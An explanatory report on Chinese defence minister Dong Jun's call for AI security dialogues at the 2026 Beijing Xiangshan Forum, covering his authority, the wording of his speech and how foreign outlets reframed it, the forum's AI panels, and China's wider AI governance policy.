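# Chinese defence minister Dong Jun's call for stronger global AI oversight, September 2026

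## What is the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, and what can a Chinese defence minister decide?

On 16 September 2026, Admiral Dong Jun, China's defence minister, told a conference of military officers, diplomats and scholars in Beijing that countries should hold security talks on artificial intelligence (AI), assess its risks together, share experience and make rules. He argued that militaries could misuse emerging technologies. News outlets reported his remarks as a call for stronger global oversight of AI.

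Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, cyber operations and weapons. Many of these uses are routine, such as software that predicts which truck engines will soon fail so that mechanics can order parts in time.

Most of the argument is about narrower things, such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. For example, many warships carry a close-in defence gun that a sailor can switch to automatic. The gun then picks out incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without anyone choosing the individual shots. Navies have had such guns for decades, and they run on fairly simple software, so a weapon can be autonomous without much that people would now call AI.

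A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a commander, who still decides. For example, a program might go through hours of drone video, mark the vehicles that look like missile launchers and rank them for an officer to check. It is still a decision-support system if the officer then orders a strike on the first vehicle in the list.

Human control is the requirement that people make decisions to use force, or be able to stop them. A drone crew has a good deal of human control if it must approve each strike and can call it off while the missile is in the air. States disagree on how much control is needed. The officer with the ranked list shows why. If the list is long and there are only seconds for each entry, the officer formally decides but may in practice be approving the software's choices without assessing them.

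### The forum

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is China's main defence conference. It began in 2006 as a "track-two" exchange between think tanks, according to *China urges joint efforts to address security challenges as int'l forum closes* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Track-two talks involve only private experts. Officials joined later, which made the forum a track 1.5 meeting. Wu Shicun, who chairs a Chinese centre for maritime research, used that label in an interview with Feng and Shen (2026) for *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, a report in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. Wu thinks the forum attracts developing countries because even a small state's defence minister gets to speak.

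The forum's hosts are military. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's article *北京香山論壇登場* (2026) names the organisers as the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies, a think tank. Dong was therefore speaking at an event whose agenda his own side had set.

The 13th edition ran from 15 to 17 September 2026 at the Beijing International Convention Center, under the theme "Build Consensus on Stability, Advance Security Governance Together". Feng and Shen describe a programme of four plenary and eight parallel sessions. The first day was mostly for expert discussions, in which around 200 experts covered the South China Sea, the Middle East, and China's relations with Japan and the United States. One panel was on AI safety. The forum formally opened on the second day, when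 Dong gave his speech.

The two attendance figures reported for the forum are compatible because they count different things. Before the opening, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin spoke of nearly 100 official delegations, including more than 60 people at the level of a minister or a chief of general staff, according to China Daily's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026). *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) gives the organisers' total of around 2,000 guests from more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations. Jiang counted the delegations that governments and organisations sent, while the organisers counted every guest, including scholars and observers, some of whom presumably came from places that sent no delegation. Xinhua blurred this distinction during the week by writing of "attendees"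 from almost 100 countries and organisations. Neither the "nearly 100" nor the "more than 100" is a count of states alone, since both include bodies such as ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.

The defence ministers of Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Cambodia and Belarus took part in the plenary sessions, according to Feng and Li, as did senior officials from Russia, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Nations. Global Times reporters saw Iranian and American representatives in the same discussion, and a Russian and a Ukrainian on the same panel.

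The United States sent Cynthia Xanthi Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia. The Pentagon confirmed this to the broadcaster Voice of America but would not say whether Carras planned to meet Dong, according to 星島日報's *香山論壇開幕多國派員出席* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Some observers took the choice as a sign of warmer military relations. Carras was more senior than the 2025 representative, the defence attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, according to Particle.news' *China’s Xiangshan Security Forum Opens in Beijing as U.S. Sends Lower-Ranking Delegate*, an automated news summary. But Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary, led the 2024 delegation, as the U.S. Department of War (then the Department of Defense) announced, and a principal director normally ranks below a deputy assistant secretary. Even a welcoming editorial,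 Global Times' *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), acknowledged that the level of the delegation "does not break with established practice". The American delegates could report Dong's proposal to Washington but were not senior enough to respond to it themselves.

People often compare the forum with the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers in Singapore organised by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Newsgd (2026), a Guangdong news site, reported that more than 550 delegates from 44 countries attended the Singapore meeting in May 2026. Xiangshan's reported attendance is several times larger, but it includes observers, and the two counts may not measure the same thing.

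The more telling difference is whom China sends. Dong spoke from the main stage in Singapore in 2024. A vice-president of the PLA's National Defense University led the Chinese delegation in 2025, and Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the same university, led it in 2026, which Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) noted with some scorn. China Daily's *Stable, sustainable military-to-military relationship stressed at security forum* (2026) called Meng's group an "expert delegation". Since Dong has missed the Singapore meeting two years running, Xiangshan has become the place where foreign militaries hear from him in person.

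### The minister and the Commission

A Chinese defence minister is outside the military chain of command, unlike the US secretary of defense, who passes the president's orders to commanders. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Formally there are two commissions, one belonging to the Communist Party and one to the state, but they function as a single institution (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The defence ministry is a department of the State Council, China's cabinet.

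The minister mainly conducts military diplomacy, as his schedule during the week of the forum illustrates. On 15 September Dong held separate meetings with defence officials from Myanmar, Brunei, Belarus, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, and with the secretary-general of ASEAN, according to Xinhua's *Chinese defense minister calls for deeper cooperation on global security* (2026). Xinhua's *China's defense minister calls for joint efforts to safeguard peace, stability* (2026) lists meetings with Thailand, Mongolia, Cambodia and Singapore the next day, after the speech. He met North Korea, Mauritania, Gabon and Somalia on the last day. Xinhua named fourteen countries over the three days, and the United States was not among them.

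The officers who command forces talk through other channels. In late August and early September, Yang Zhibin, head of the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which covers Taiwan, held a first bilateral meeting with Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific. If the two militaries ever agree on what drones near the island may do, officers like these would have to carry out the agreement.

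The post used to carry more authority. In the first decades of the People's Republic, powerful commanders such as Peng Dehuai and Lin Biao held it, and the ministry had more departments of its own. A constitutional revision in 1982 gave the ministry its present form. Until 2008 the minister was usually also a vice-chairman of the Commission, and after that an ordinary member.

Dong is the first defence minister without a seat on the Central Military Commission. He also lacks the senior cabinet rank of state councillor, which his predecessors since 1982 had held. When he took office, some commentators concluded that he could carry out decisions but had little part in making them.

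Dong is a career naval officer. Born in Yantai, Shandong province, in 1961, he entered the Dalian Naval Academy in 1978 and rose through staff and fleet posts to become deputy commander of the East Sea Fleet in 2013. In 2017 he became deputy commander of the Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea. In 2021 he was promoted to admiral and took command of the navy. On 29 December 2023 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, appointed him defence minister, the first from the navy. The post had been empty for two months, since the removal of Li Shangfu, who had held it for about seven months.

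Li's removal in 2023 came early in a purge that has since emptied most of the Commission, which had seven members in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who had run the PLA's political work. Zhang Youxia, the vice-chairman directly under Xi, was purged in January 2026. On 28 August the legislature's Standing Committee formally removed him and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, from the state commission. AsiaOne reported that this left two active members, including Xi. The other is Zhang Shengmin, a vice-chairman.

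On 21 September, five days after Dong's speech, the party leadership expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party and the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reported accusations including disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty. Two days later, the newspaper's analysis *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) described a military more firmly under Xi's control but with key posts still vacant. The purges also changed the forum's welcome banquet, where Zhang Youxia had given the speech in 2025. In 2026 a civilian, Vice-President Han Zheng, gave it, while Zhang Shengmin and Dong attended.

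The purges' effect on Dong's own standing is less clear. In November 2024 the Financial Times reported that he was under investigation for corruption, which the defence ministry called "pure fabrications". The same newspaper reported in April 2025 that investigators had apparently cleared him after an initial look. He has outlasted most of the generals who outranked him, and he still travels abroad as minister. In November 2026 he made the first visits by a Chinese defence minister to Italy in 18 years and to Britain in 26. But at the end of August the party had still not put him on the Commission, although five of its seven seats were empty. Beijing Bulletin notes that his two predecessors, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, have both received suspended death sentences. Dong therefore has good reason to keep to an agreed text.

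The text of Dong's speech does seem to have been agreed. At the banquet on 15 September, the evening before Dong spoke, Han Zheng called for faster work on rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space and other "emerging domains", the official Chinese term for new fields of technology that matter to security. In Sing Tao Daily's account, this was the last of Han's four proposals. Han is a civilian and Dong a uniformed officer, so it is probably not a coincidence that they made much the same point within a day of each other. Because Dong lacks personal power, his speech is fairly good evidence of what the Chinese leadership wants foreign militaries to hear about AI.

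It is much weaker evidence of what the PLA will do. Dong runs neither the Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons purchases, nor the Joint Staff Department, which handles operations. Both belong to the Commission. He could propose and host talks, and his ministry could staff them, but he had no authority to halt a drone purchase or to tell a theatre commander how much human control a strike requires. A commitment of that sort would have to come from the Commission as an order or regulation, or from Xi in an agreement with another head of state.

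## What did Dong Jun say about AI, and how was it reported?

Dong mentioned AI by name once, in a short passage of a speech that was mostly about other things. The fullest Chinese version is in *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. It reads like a hurried transcript of live audio. A few phrases make no sense, and in one place the word for "emerging" is written with a wrong but similar-sounding character. The AI passage seems reliable, however, because *董军喊话防范新兴领域军事化滥用* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet Knews, has nearly the same wording, with the same items in the same order.

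### The passage on AI

Dong first called for stronger security governance in emerging domains. In close translation, he then said that these domains hold hidden worries, such as militarised misuse and the transmission of risks across boundaries. He said all parties should therefore prepare before trouble comes and consult one another about holding security dialogues on AI, outer space, the deep sea and similar fields. He also said they should strengthen risk assessment, experience-sharing and rule-making so that emerging technologies can better benefit all of human society.

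The phrase "militarised misuse" (junshihua lanyong) covers more than misuse by armed forces. It would also apply to an insurgent group that put target-recognition software on home-made drones. Dong did not explain which military uses of AI he would consider misuse and which he would accept, so any government can assume that he was not referring to its own.

The word for crossing boundaries, kuajie, can refer to national borders or to the lines between fields of activity. If Dong meant borders, he may have been thinking of something like a cyber weapon that spreads uncontrolled to a neighbouring country's power grid. If he meant fields, an example would be a fault in trading software that causes a financial panic and then a security crisis. Earlier in the speech he used the same word for transmission when he warned that emerging risks could pass into the security sphere. This slightly favours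 fields, though he may have meant both.

The Chinese word for security, anquan, also means safety, and Global Times translated it as "safety" in the English name of the forum's AI session. The dialogues Dong had in mind could therefore cover accidents and malfunctions as well as attacks.

### What the requests would commit anyone to

Dong's proposal for security dialogues is weaker than it looks in English. Sputnik's text uses the phrase gongshang kaizhan, which means to consult together about starting something, so strictly he was proposing that countries discuss starting the dialogues. Knews reports a firmer version, in which he called on countries to "actively carry out" the dialogues. He did not say in either version who should invite whom.

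In the Chinese text, the word for "together" applies to the consultations, not to risk assessment (fengxian yanpan), so each military could assess risks alone, though Dong may well have meant a joint effort. A defence ministry could comply by asking its own officers for a secret study of what its underwater drones might do if they lost contact. China's *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a paper on military AI submitted to the United Nations in 2025, had already called for forward-looking risk assessment.

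Militaries would give up little by sharing experience, since each would choose what to share. A navy could explain how it trains officers to check a targeting program's suggestions without admitting how often the program had been wrong. But other navies would probably most like to hear about those failures.

Dong's call for rules was his most ambitious request and his least specific. The word he used, *guize*, covers anything from a voluntary code of conduct to a treaty. He did not say whether the rules should be binding, or whether they should restrict weapons themselves or only how commanders use them.

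Dong did not say which body should hold the talks or write the rules. He also did not set a date or propose a limit on any weapon. Elsewhere in the speech he backed closer coordination among the United Nations, ASEAN, the African Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, but he did not propose that any of them handle AI.

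Dong is also not reported to have mentioned human control or autonomous weapons. In the UN paper, China asked that people control the relevant weapon systems and that major powers not use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Dong's remarks were less detailed, but this doesn't show that China has retreated from those positions, because he had only a few sentences for AI, space and the deep sea. The speech contains no new Chinese commitment on military AI.

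Dong told "all parties" what they should do on AI but made no separate offer from the Chinese military. He offered more on disaster relief, saying the military was willing to do all it could to help and listing joint rescue work, early warning and humanitarian aid.

### The rest of the speech

Dong raised AI near the end of his speech, as one of several fields for practical cooperation, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國防長在北京香山論壇倡議推動世界持久和平* (2026). He opened by calling this a fragile moment for international security, then set out six principles. He said countries should build consensus around a new concept of security, keep stability through multilateralism, guard against risk by remembering history, settle problems by dialogue, pursue development together and deepen cooperation through action.

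Much of the speech was aimed at specific targets, though he seems not to have named them. He warned against hidden forms of hegemonism, militarism and historical revisionism. Chinese officials usually use the first term for the United States and the other two for Japan. He also attacked people who try to hijack a whole region's interests for their own gain or their circle's, and called for joint efforts to rein in such provocations.

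To the many delegates from poorer countries, Dong argued that development is the greatest guarantee of security. He said security problems usually grow out of unequal development and unequal rights, so the real cure is to narrow the gap between North and South. He invited everyone to share in China's growth and offered what he called a new type of security partnership, with exchanges among think tanks, military academies, younger officers and front-line units. Those exchanges might well include discussion of AI, but Dong did not say so.

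### From "governance" to "oversight"

The official summary of Dong's speech did not mention AI. Xinhua's *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the opening, reduces his passage on AI to one phrase about strengthening security governance in emerging domains. This is the fourth of five things that the Chinese military is willing to work on with others. The rest are mutual trust, international coordination, the ability to keep common security, and what the Chinese call public security goods, such as peacekeeping and naval escorts. Xinhua's short English report, *China's defense minister urges vigilance against hegemonism, militarism* (2026), omits even the emerging domains, but includes the warnings about history and a line about preventing crises before they erupt.

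Bloomberg and The Straits Times, by contrast, wrote that Dong had called for stronger oversight of AI, and that is how the speech became known abroad. Infox's *Китай призвал усилить международный контроль за искусственным интеллектом* (2026), a Russian news site's account of the Bloomberg report, used stronger terms. It said Dong had urged states to resume and tighten control over AI development, and it changed his request for rule-making into one for regulations and "control mechanisms". It also mentioned that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a pause in AI development four days earlier. Nothing in Dong's reported words concerns the pace of civilian AI research, but a reader of the Infox article could easily conclude that he was backing a pause.

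In Sputnik's text of the speech, Dong used the word zhili (governance). The text contains no Chinese word for supervision, and Dong is not reported to have used either of the two common among Chinese officials, jiandu (supervision) and jianguan (regulation or supervision). He used guizhi (to regulate or rein in) once, in the passage about provocations.

The day before, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had been more direct. When a journalist asked about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down, he spoke of the need to "calibrate regulation and governance on AI" and to strengthen safeguards so that it does not get out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese officials were therefore willing to talk about regulating AI that week, but Guo was discussing AI in general, including China's own laws and ethical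 rules, while Dong was addressing foreign militaries.

Oversight requires an overseer, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear plants and reports what they find. Governance, as Chinese officials use the word, is broad enough to include a yearly meeting at which officers exchange information and nobody inspects anything. Dong asked for rules but did not ask for anyone to check that they were followed. "Oversight" was still an understandable choice for a headline, since rules often come with some checking.

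The remark about rivalry with the United States almost certainly came from reporters, not Dong, because nothing like it appears in the Chinese text. Infox attributes to him the opinion that AI is intensifying competition with Washington. *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, even gives the rivalry as his reason for wanting more control over AI.

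The mistake may come from the English word "as", which journalists use to place an event beside its background and which a translator can take to mean "because". Two English headlines from the same day use it this way, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) from the Singapore broadcaster CNA and *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* from the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News. The Hürriyet article makes clear that the rivalry in its headline came from a separate appearance in Washington the day before by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who defended limits on other countries' access to advanced chips and accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models.

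CNA's "dialogue" and Hürriyet's "cooperation" are both closer to what Dong said than "oversight" is.

### His 2024 and 2025 speeches

Dong had raised a different complaint about technology at the forum in 2024, when he warned against "the proliferation of national security concepts" and said that new technologies should better benefit all mankind. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s defence minister calls for ‘negotiation’ to end Ukraine, Gaza wars* described this as a likely reference to American efforts to keep advanced technology from China. On that reading, Dong was objecting that some governments saw too many dangers in technology and used them as a reason not to sell it.

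In 2026 he ended the AI passage with almost the same wish, that emerging technologies should better benefit human society, but he now presented military misuse and spreading risk as the obstacle. The main change in his position seems to be that he listed dangers himself instead of complaining about the dangers other people listed. The change is real, though the new passage commits nobody to much. He has not necessarily dropped the old complaint, since the Chinese government still objects to chip controls.

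His 2025 speech is harder to use as evidence of his views on AI. It lasted about half an hour, and Sim and Zhao, in *China’s defence minister warns against Western ‘bullying’, rallies regional allies*, describe it as familiar attacks on Western groupings in which he named no country. The Star's *China's defence minister urges greater unity to avoid 'law of the jungle'* (2025) calls it more hawkish than the 2024 speech. In *China's defense chief warns against revived hegemonism*, Jiang (2025) reports that Dong criticised those who were "blindly emphasizing absolute military superiority". China's diplomats also make this charge about AI, but in Jiang's report Dong was talking about military power in general. Xinhua's *China's defense minister pledges greater efforts to safeguard world peace* (2025) highlights his promises of military trust and concrete action.

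None of these accounts reports him mentioning AI in 2025. That is weak evidence that he did not, since Xinhua's reports of the 2026 speech also omit AI, which he certainly mentioned there. It is safer to say that the 2026 speech was the first in which his remarks on AI made international news. His habit of not naming countries is better established, and is another reason to doubt that he talked openly about competing with the United States.

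### The forum's AI sessions

AI was more prominent at the forum than in the minister's speech. On the morning of 15 September, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, published a commentary by Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science, *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026). Xie wrote that AI had more weight on the agenda than before, with interviews, a parallel session and closed seminars. But none of the four plenary sessions was about AI. They covered international order, local conflicts, Asia-Pacific security and the role of developing countries.

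Xie was also more specific than Dong about the risks, warning that biased data could make a strategic misjudgement worse and that an out-of-control autonomous system could escalate a conflict. He recalled that guests at earlier forums had asked for much more than dialogue. Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, wanted a binding international mechanism to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI, compared the threat from militarised AI to that from nuclear weapons and wanted international agreements to contain it.

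The main AI event that day was a panel moderated by Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. One of his two guests was Vladimir Norov, a retired Uzbek diplomat who has served as foreign minister and led the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Feng and Shen reported that Norov told the panel the world needs "an institution for human oversight, to supervise AI development". He thought the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body proposed by China, could do the job. The call for an AI supervisor at the forum therefore came from Norov, the day before Dong spoke.

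Xie Luying (2026) reports more of Norov's remarks on military AI in *与会人士呼吁凝聚共识，推动人工智能向善发展*, an article for a Chinese state news portal. Norov warned that a military could misjudge its rival because of autonomous weapons, drones that identify their own targets, or AI "hallucinations", in which a system produces false information that looks real. He thought humans must always keep effective control, but that a complete ban on military AI was unrealistic. He proposed a notification system modelled on nuclear arms control, through which governments, companies and research institutes would tell one another about high-risk developments. This is much more concrete than anything Dong proposed, since it at least identifies who would share information and what they would share.

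The other guest, Obaid Al Ketbi, is a former general and diplomat from the United Arab Emirates. He wanted governments to set clear red lines for AI in military operations, companies to take responsibility for their products, and experts to verify that everyone complied. He also called for security audits of multinational AI companies that work in conflict zones, and wanted people to know who developed a system, who is using it and why. The audits are the closest anyone on the panel came to describing oversight in the ordinary English sense. However, they would apply to companies, and Al Ketbi did not explain how outside experts would gain access to an army's own systems.

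Zhu stayed closer to the official position. He called technical progress inevitable and said the hard part was setting limits and a minimum level of safety. He also wanted people to remain accountable for what AI does. Like Dong, he did not say who should enforce any of this.

On the afternoon of 16 September, after Dong's speech, specialists met in a parallel session on the risks and control of emerging military technology. In *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道*, a report for PLA Daily, Pei (2026) quotes several Chinese experts who were more pessimistic than Dong. One of them, Shang Shimin of the Academy of Military Science, thought people were giving up control of technology without noticing.

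Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control centre at a Chinese state think tank, explained why the methods of nuclear arms control do not carry over easily to AI. Nuclear treaties have established ways to check compliance. AI changes quickly, many different organisations build it, and the same program can have civilian or military uses. Rules therefore arrive late, and compliance is hard to verify. This matters for Dong's request for rule-making, because rules may not reassure anyone if compliance cannot be checked.

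Zhao Weibin, a researcher in the forum's secretariat, said the emerging domains had too many voluntary principles ("soft law") and too few binding obligations ("hard law"). She cited space, where the law dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and cyberspace, which still has no generally accepted binding rules. By that standard, another round of dialogue could easily produce more soft law. Zhao also insisted that all countries should write the rules together and that no exclusive set of rules should replace generally accepted ones. China often makes this argument against arrangements led by Western states.

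David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, an American think tank, told Global Times that AI arms control was not yet possible. "The best thing we can do is engage in dialogue", he said, so that each country can learn how others see the technology and what they do with it. Of the foreign experts quoted that week, Santoro came closest to Dong's proposal, but he made a more modest case for dialogue than Dong did, supporting it as the best option available for now.

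Francesca Giovannini, who runs a nuclear policy project at Harvard, was more hopeful about arms control if it changes its methods. In *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*, Xu (2026) reports her concern that inspectors can count missiles and warheads but not AI. The "behavioral" arms control in the title would presumably restrict how states use a technology instead of how much of it they have. For example, a rule against letting software order a nuclear launch would not depend on knowing how many AI systems a country owns.

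Many delegates shared Dong's worries in general terms. The Reuters report *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) describes a range of them as afraid of unchecked AI development and technological rivalry. Panellists told the forum that AI had dangerously shortened the time in which governments and militaries make decisions, while misinformation destroyed public trust before they could respond. Ravindra Singh Panwar, an Indian military researcher, praised the forum as a good place to discuss such new problems. But none of the foreign delegates quoted in these reports accepted or rejected Dong's invitation to hold security dialogues on AI.

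## How does the call fit China's policy on AI, and why did it come then?

Dong's requests on AI were mostly existing Chinese policy. The Chinese government had already asked for risk assessment, information exchange and common rules in a series of documents on global AI governance published since 2023. Dong's contribution was to put these requests to foreign militaries, which the civilian documents hardly address.

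### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short, non-binding statement of principles. In it, the Chinese government called for testing of AI systems, human control and an equal right for every country to develop AI. It also objected to governments using technological monopolies to cut others off from AI supplies, and supported talks within the United Nations on a new international institution for AI. In the one sentence on military AI, it asked all countries, especially large ones, to develop and use the technology prudently and responsibly.

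The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. It turned the principles into areas of work, such as computing infrastructure, technical standards and help for poorer countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Yao (2026) argues in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, that governments have since moved from principles to institutions and projects. Yao also finds that governments now give security somewhat less weight in their AI policies as they concentrate on growth.

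Xi spoke at the conference on 17 July 2026 and offered four "observations". China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a Xinhua report on an English-language military news site, summarises them. He wanted countries to share innovation and support open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He also asked for more awareness of risk and for AI to stay under human control. The other two were about respect for different civilisations and about better global governance, with an important role for the UN.

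Xi included his complaint about "overstretching" national security in the observation on risk, alongside human control. He thus treated foreign limits on what China may buy as a matter of AI safety as well as trade.

The speech was also aimed at developing countries. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. He named ASEAN, the African Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation among the groups China would work with on AI. Dong named the same three in September when he talked about security coordination.

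Neither account reports Xi mentioning armed forces. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, went through the speech point by point at a UN meeting in Xi'an in August, and *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (Sun, 2026), the text of that talk, does not mention them either. Dong added little to the small amount of public information about what Xi's principles meant for soldiers.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

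Just before the 2026 conference, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese state media describe it as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that promotes global AI governance. Only some months earlier, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, had reported that the body's timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear.

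The body's powers seem modest. Ng and Chan report no inspectors, licences or penalties, and no duty for members to open their laboratories, let alone their armed forces, to one another. A body of this kind can hold meetings, train officials and draft standards that members are free to ignore. It has no known power to supervise AI development, although Vladimir Norov told the Xiangshan forum that it could do so.

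The organisation's legal status is less certain. In August, Sun listed it among the things China had already "established", but a signed treaty usually still has to be ratified before it comes into force. It is therefore safer to call China and the 29 other countries founding signatories than full members. In September, Singapore was considering an invitation to join, according to a headline carried by The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

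George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that the Shanghai organisation can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India have signed up to Pax Silica. If Chen is right, the Chinese and American militaries are unlikely to use the Shanghai organisation to discuss AI.

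### What the main positions mean in practice

Chinese officials often repeat four positions, each of which has practical consequences: the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, development and security deserve equal weight, humans must stay in control, and no one should stretch the concept of national security too far.

Calling the UN the "main channel" is partly a claim about who should have a say. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, but they have no seat in groups such as the G7. Sun asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits". China's own organisation in Shanghai does not fit this position well, since it is a separate body with far fewer members than the UN. Yao notes that the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, have rejected duplication in AI governance.

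The UN now has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly restricted both to non-military AI, so the talks Dong wanted would have to take place elsewhere, perhaps in the UN's separate discussions on weapons.

China's formula of "equal weight" for development and security slightly favours development. The latest Chinese guidance on AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It promises to give both equal emphasis but, in the same sentence, calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". As a result, Chinese regulators try to match safeguards to the risk of each use and do not ask developers to slow down. For example, an online shop's chatbot would need fewer checks than a program that runs a power station.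 The formula also lets officials reject a pause in AI development without seeming to oppose safety.

China has already given some guidance on what human control means for civilian AI. Guidelines issued in May 2026 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other agencies say users should keep the final decision over what an AI agent does on its own. An agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or changing files, as well as answering questions. It is much less clear what human control means for weapons, because China would ban only autonomous weapons that meet conditions it has set itself.

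The complaint about overstretching national security is chiefly about chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, partly because the PLA might use them. It has revised the rules several times. Chinese officials object that the restrictions also hurt civilian companies, since a chip that could train a targeting program could also train a translation app. American officials can use the same fact to defend the restrictions, because outsiders would find it very hard to tell which of the two a chip in China was being used for.

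Dong's warning about military misuse does not help China's case here, because if armies may misuse AI, a government has more reason to keep the best chips from a rival army. China would presumably reply that all countries should deal with the danger through common rules, so that no single country decides who may buy what. But China restricts exports too. It requires export licences for several rare earths, which are metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles, and cites national security as a reason. It is therefore hard to read its objection as one to export controls in general.

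### What Framework 3.0 recommends

The committee released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, two days before Dong's speech, at the opening of China's annual National Cybersecurity Week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, research institutes and companies helped write the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The notice presents the whole series, which began in 2024, as carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative.

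The document sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, as when a model invents facts, an attacker poisons the training data, or a chip has a hidden back door. Application risks come from how the technology is used. For instance, a thief might steal an AI agent's login, or a surgical robot might misread its camera images and injure a patient. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

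Some of the technical standards committee's classification is political. Its list of inherent risks includes supply-chain trouble caused by "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to block others, wording that closely follows Xi's 2023 initiative. But the risk is also a practical one for a Chinese company that suddenly loses its supply of chips or software updates.

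The committee, by contrast, is fairly even-handed about open and closed models, although China's leading developers favour open ones. It complains that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, and that outsiders have trouble auditing them. It also accepts that users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer cannot then fix every copy.

The biggest change from earlier versions is the attention to agents and to "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained that AI used to answer questions but now carries out tasks, so its mistakes in cyberspace can have physical effects (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026, edited from an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV). The committee's preface also describes risks passing from cyberspace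 into the physical world. This gives a little more support to the reading that Dong's warning about risks that cross boundaries meant boundaries between fields of activity, though he may not have had the document in mind.

Its recommendations are mostly for companies, which should build safety into every stage of a product from design to withdrawal. Government departments should write rules and standards and provide oversight. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, describes three layers of checking, in which a company assesses its own system, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres, said in the same report that much of the testing is still missing and that China urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned data, for back doors in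 open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

The framework is not binding. Wen called it a benchmark, or a ruler in the Chinese version of the interview, against which regulators may measure a company. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of that version on a Chinese-language site in Canada, Wen also argues that companies gain their users' trust by complying. Being measured by regulators is probably a stronger reason to comply than gaining trust, because a Chinese company that ignores a document its regulator helped to produce is taking a risk, even if it breaks no law. China also has binding rules, such as its measures on generative AI services, but no general AI law. Sun said in August that the government was speeding up research on one.

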